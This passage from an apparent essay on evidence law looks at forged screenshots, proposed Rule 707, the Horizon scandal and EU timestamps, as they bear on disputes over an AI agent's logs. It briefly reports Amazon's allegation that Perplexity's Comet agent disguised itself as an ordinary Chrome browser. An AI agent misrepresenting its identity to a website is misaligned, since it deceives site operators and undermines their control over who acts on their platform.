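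The emoji in the image was especially hard to explain. It came with iOS 13, but an iPhone 5 can't run anything later than iOS 10, according to Law Street Media's *Sexual Harassment Lawsuit Dismissed After Evidence Shows Plaintiff Fabricated Key Evidence*. Goldman's *Emoji Version Variations Help Identify Fabricated Evidence* quotes the trial court's conclusion: "This image is a fabrication."

The trial court found the forgery proven by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than the one for admission. It dismissed her remaining claims and ordered her and her lawyers to pay $157,026.27. The appeal court upheld the dismissal but cancelled the penalty against the lawyers because the trial court had not expressly found that they acted in bad faith. It sent that question back to the trial court.

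The forgery failed because the nurse had to explain how she made the image, and her explanation could be checked against the file and the phones. This did not require software that detects generated images. The customer could question an operator's screenshot in much the same way, by asking for the original file, the browser's version, the window size and the log entry for the capture. If the screenshot showed a logo that the streaming site adopted only after the date of the cancellation, that would be as damaging as the emoji was to the nurse.

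If the operator changed the words on a real account page before the capture, the customer wouldn't discover it by asking these questions and would need the site's own records.

The nurse's handling of her phones also counted against her. Under Rule 37(e) of the civil procedure rules, if a party destroyed electronic evidence intending to deprive the other side of it, a court can dismiss the case or tell the jury to presume the evidence was unfavorable to that party. An operator that routinely deletes logs before it has reason to expect a lawsuit wouldn't normally face these penalties. The customer should therefore ask both companies in writing to preserve their records as soon as she sees the charge.

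*Rossbach* concerned a person's phone, so it gives only indirect guidance on agents. In a prominent lawsuit over a browser agent, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, an AI browser that can shop for a user. Amazon alleged that the agent presented itself to its site as an ordinary Chrome browser, and Perplexity argued that customers may choose an agent to shop for them. The parties mainly disagree about whether the agent was allowed on the site, and a ruling on that would not settle how much weight to give an agent's log.

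### Proposed Rule 707

American rule-makers have considered a rule for machine-generated evidence, proposed Rule 707. A party that offers a machine's output without an expert witness would have to meet the standard for expert testimony. The output would have to help the jury, rest on sufficient data and come from reliable methods that suit the facts of the case. The rule would apply only to output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the committee's example of an AI report concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis.

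A log line such as "Clicked element ref_5" contains no expert opinion, so the rule would probably not affect it. The rule is more likely to apply to a model judge's verdict that the agent had completed the cancellation. The operator might then have to show that the judge was accurate on runs like this one. That could be difficult, since WebVoyager's judge did much worse on another agent's runs than in its developers' own tests.

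The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that the proposal's term "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, includes a computer printout. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, worried about the proposal's effect on routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. The restriction to expert-like output partly answers these objections, but parties would surely argue over which output qualifies. The Department of Justice and the American Bar Association thought the existing rule on experts was enough. Others worried about the cost of the technical experts a party might need, which is a serious concern for a customer facing a large company.

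The proposal would also do little about forgeries, because it covers output that a party admits came from a machine. Someone who offers a fake screenshot will claim it is a genuine picture of a webpage.

The evidence committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for public comment, with the Department of Justice opposed. The comment period closed on 16 February 2026. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the draft, and in June its parent committee sent it back for more work. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports plans for a small conference on the draft in autumn 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years, even if work resumes quickly.

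Papers from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) favoured waiting before adding a rule on deepfakes, because the existing rules might be flexible enough. The committee has also discussed a draft rule to hold in reserve. It would require a party alleging an AI forgery to produce some evidence of one, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely genuine than not. *Rossbach* gives some support for waiting, because the existing rules worked there, but the forgery was poor and the hospital could pay for an expert.

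### When English courts trusted the computer

Software records can be wrong even when nobody has forged them. Until 1999, the law in England and Wales required prosecutors who relied on a computer's records to show that it had been working properly. After Parliament repealed that requirement, courts presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence to the contrary.

In the following years the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, largely on the basis of shortfalls shown in Horizon, its accounting system. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that staff at Fujitsu, the supplier, could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the branch knowing. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and the Ministry of Justice opened a review of how criminal courts treat computer evidence in January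 2025.

The accused had to find a fault in a system they couldn't inspect, and the records that might have revealed one belonged to the Post Office and its supplier. The streaming customer would have much the same difficulty if the harness logged a click it never performed. In larger civil claims in England, the court treats a party as accepting that a disclosed document is authentic unless she gives notice in time that she wants it proved at trial. The customer should send that notice if she doubts the operator's log, and ask for the harness's bug reports as well.

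EU law, by contrast, applies a presumption to a particular safeguard, not to computers in general. Courts in the EU presume that a "qualified" timestamp from a supervised provider shows the right date and time, and that the stamped data have not changed since. If an operator had its log stamped at 14:05 and the customer claimed that the operator rewrote it a month later, she would need evidence to rebut the presumption. She could still argue that the log was already wrong at 14:05.
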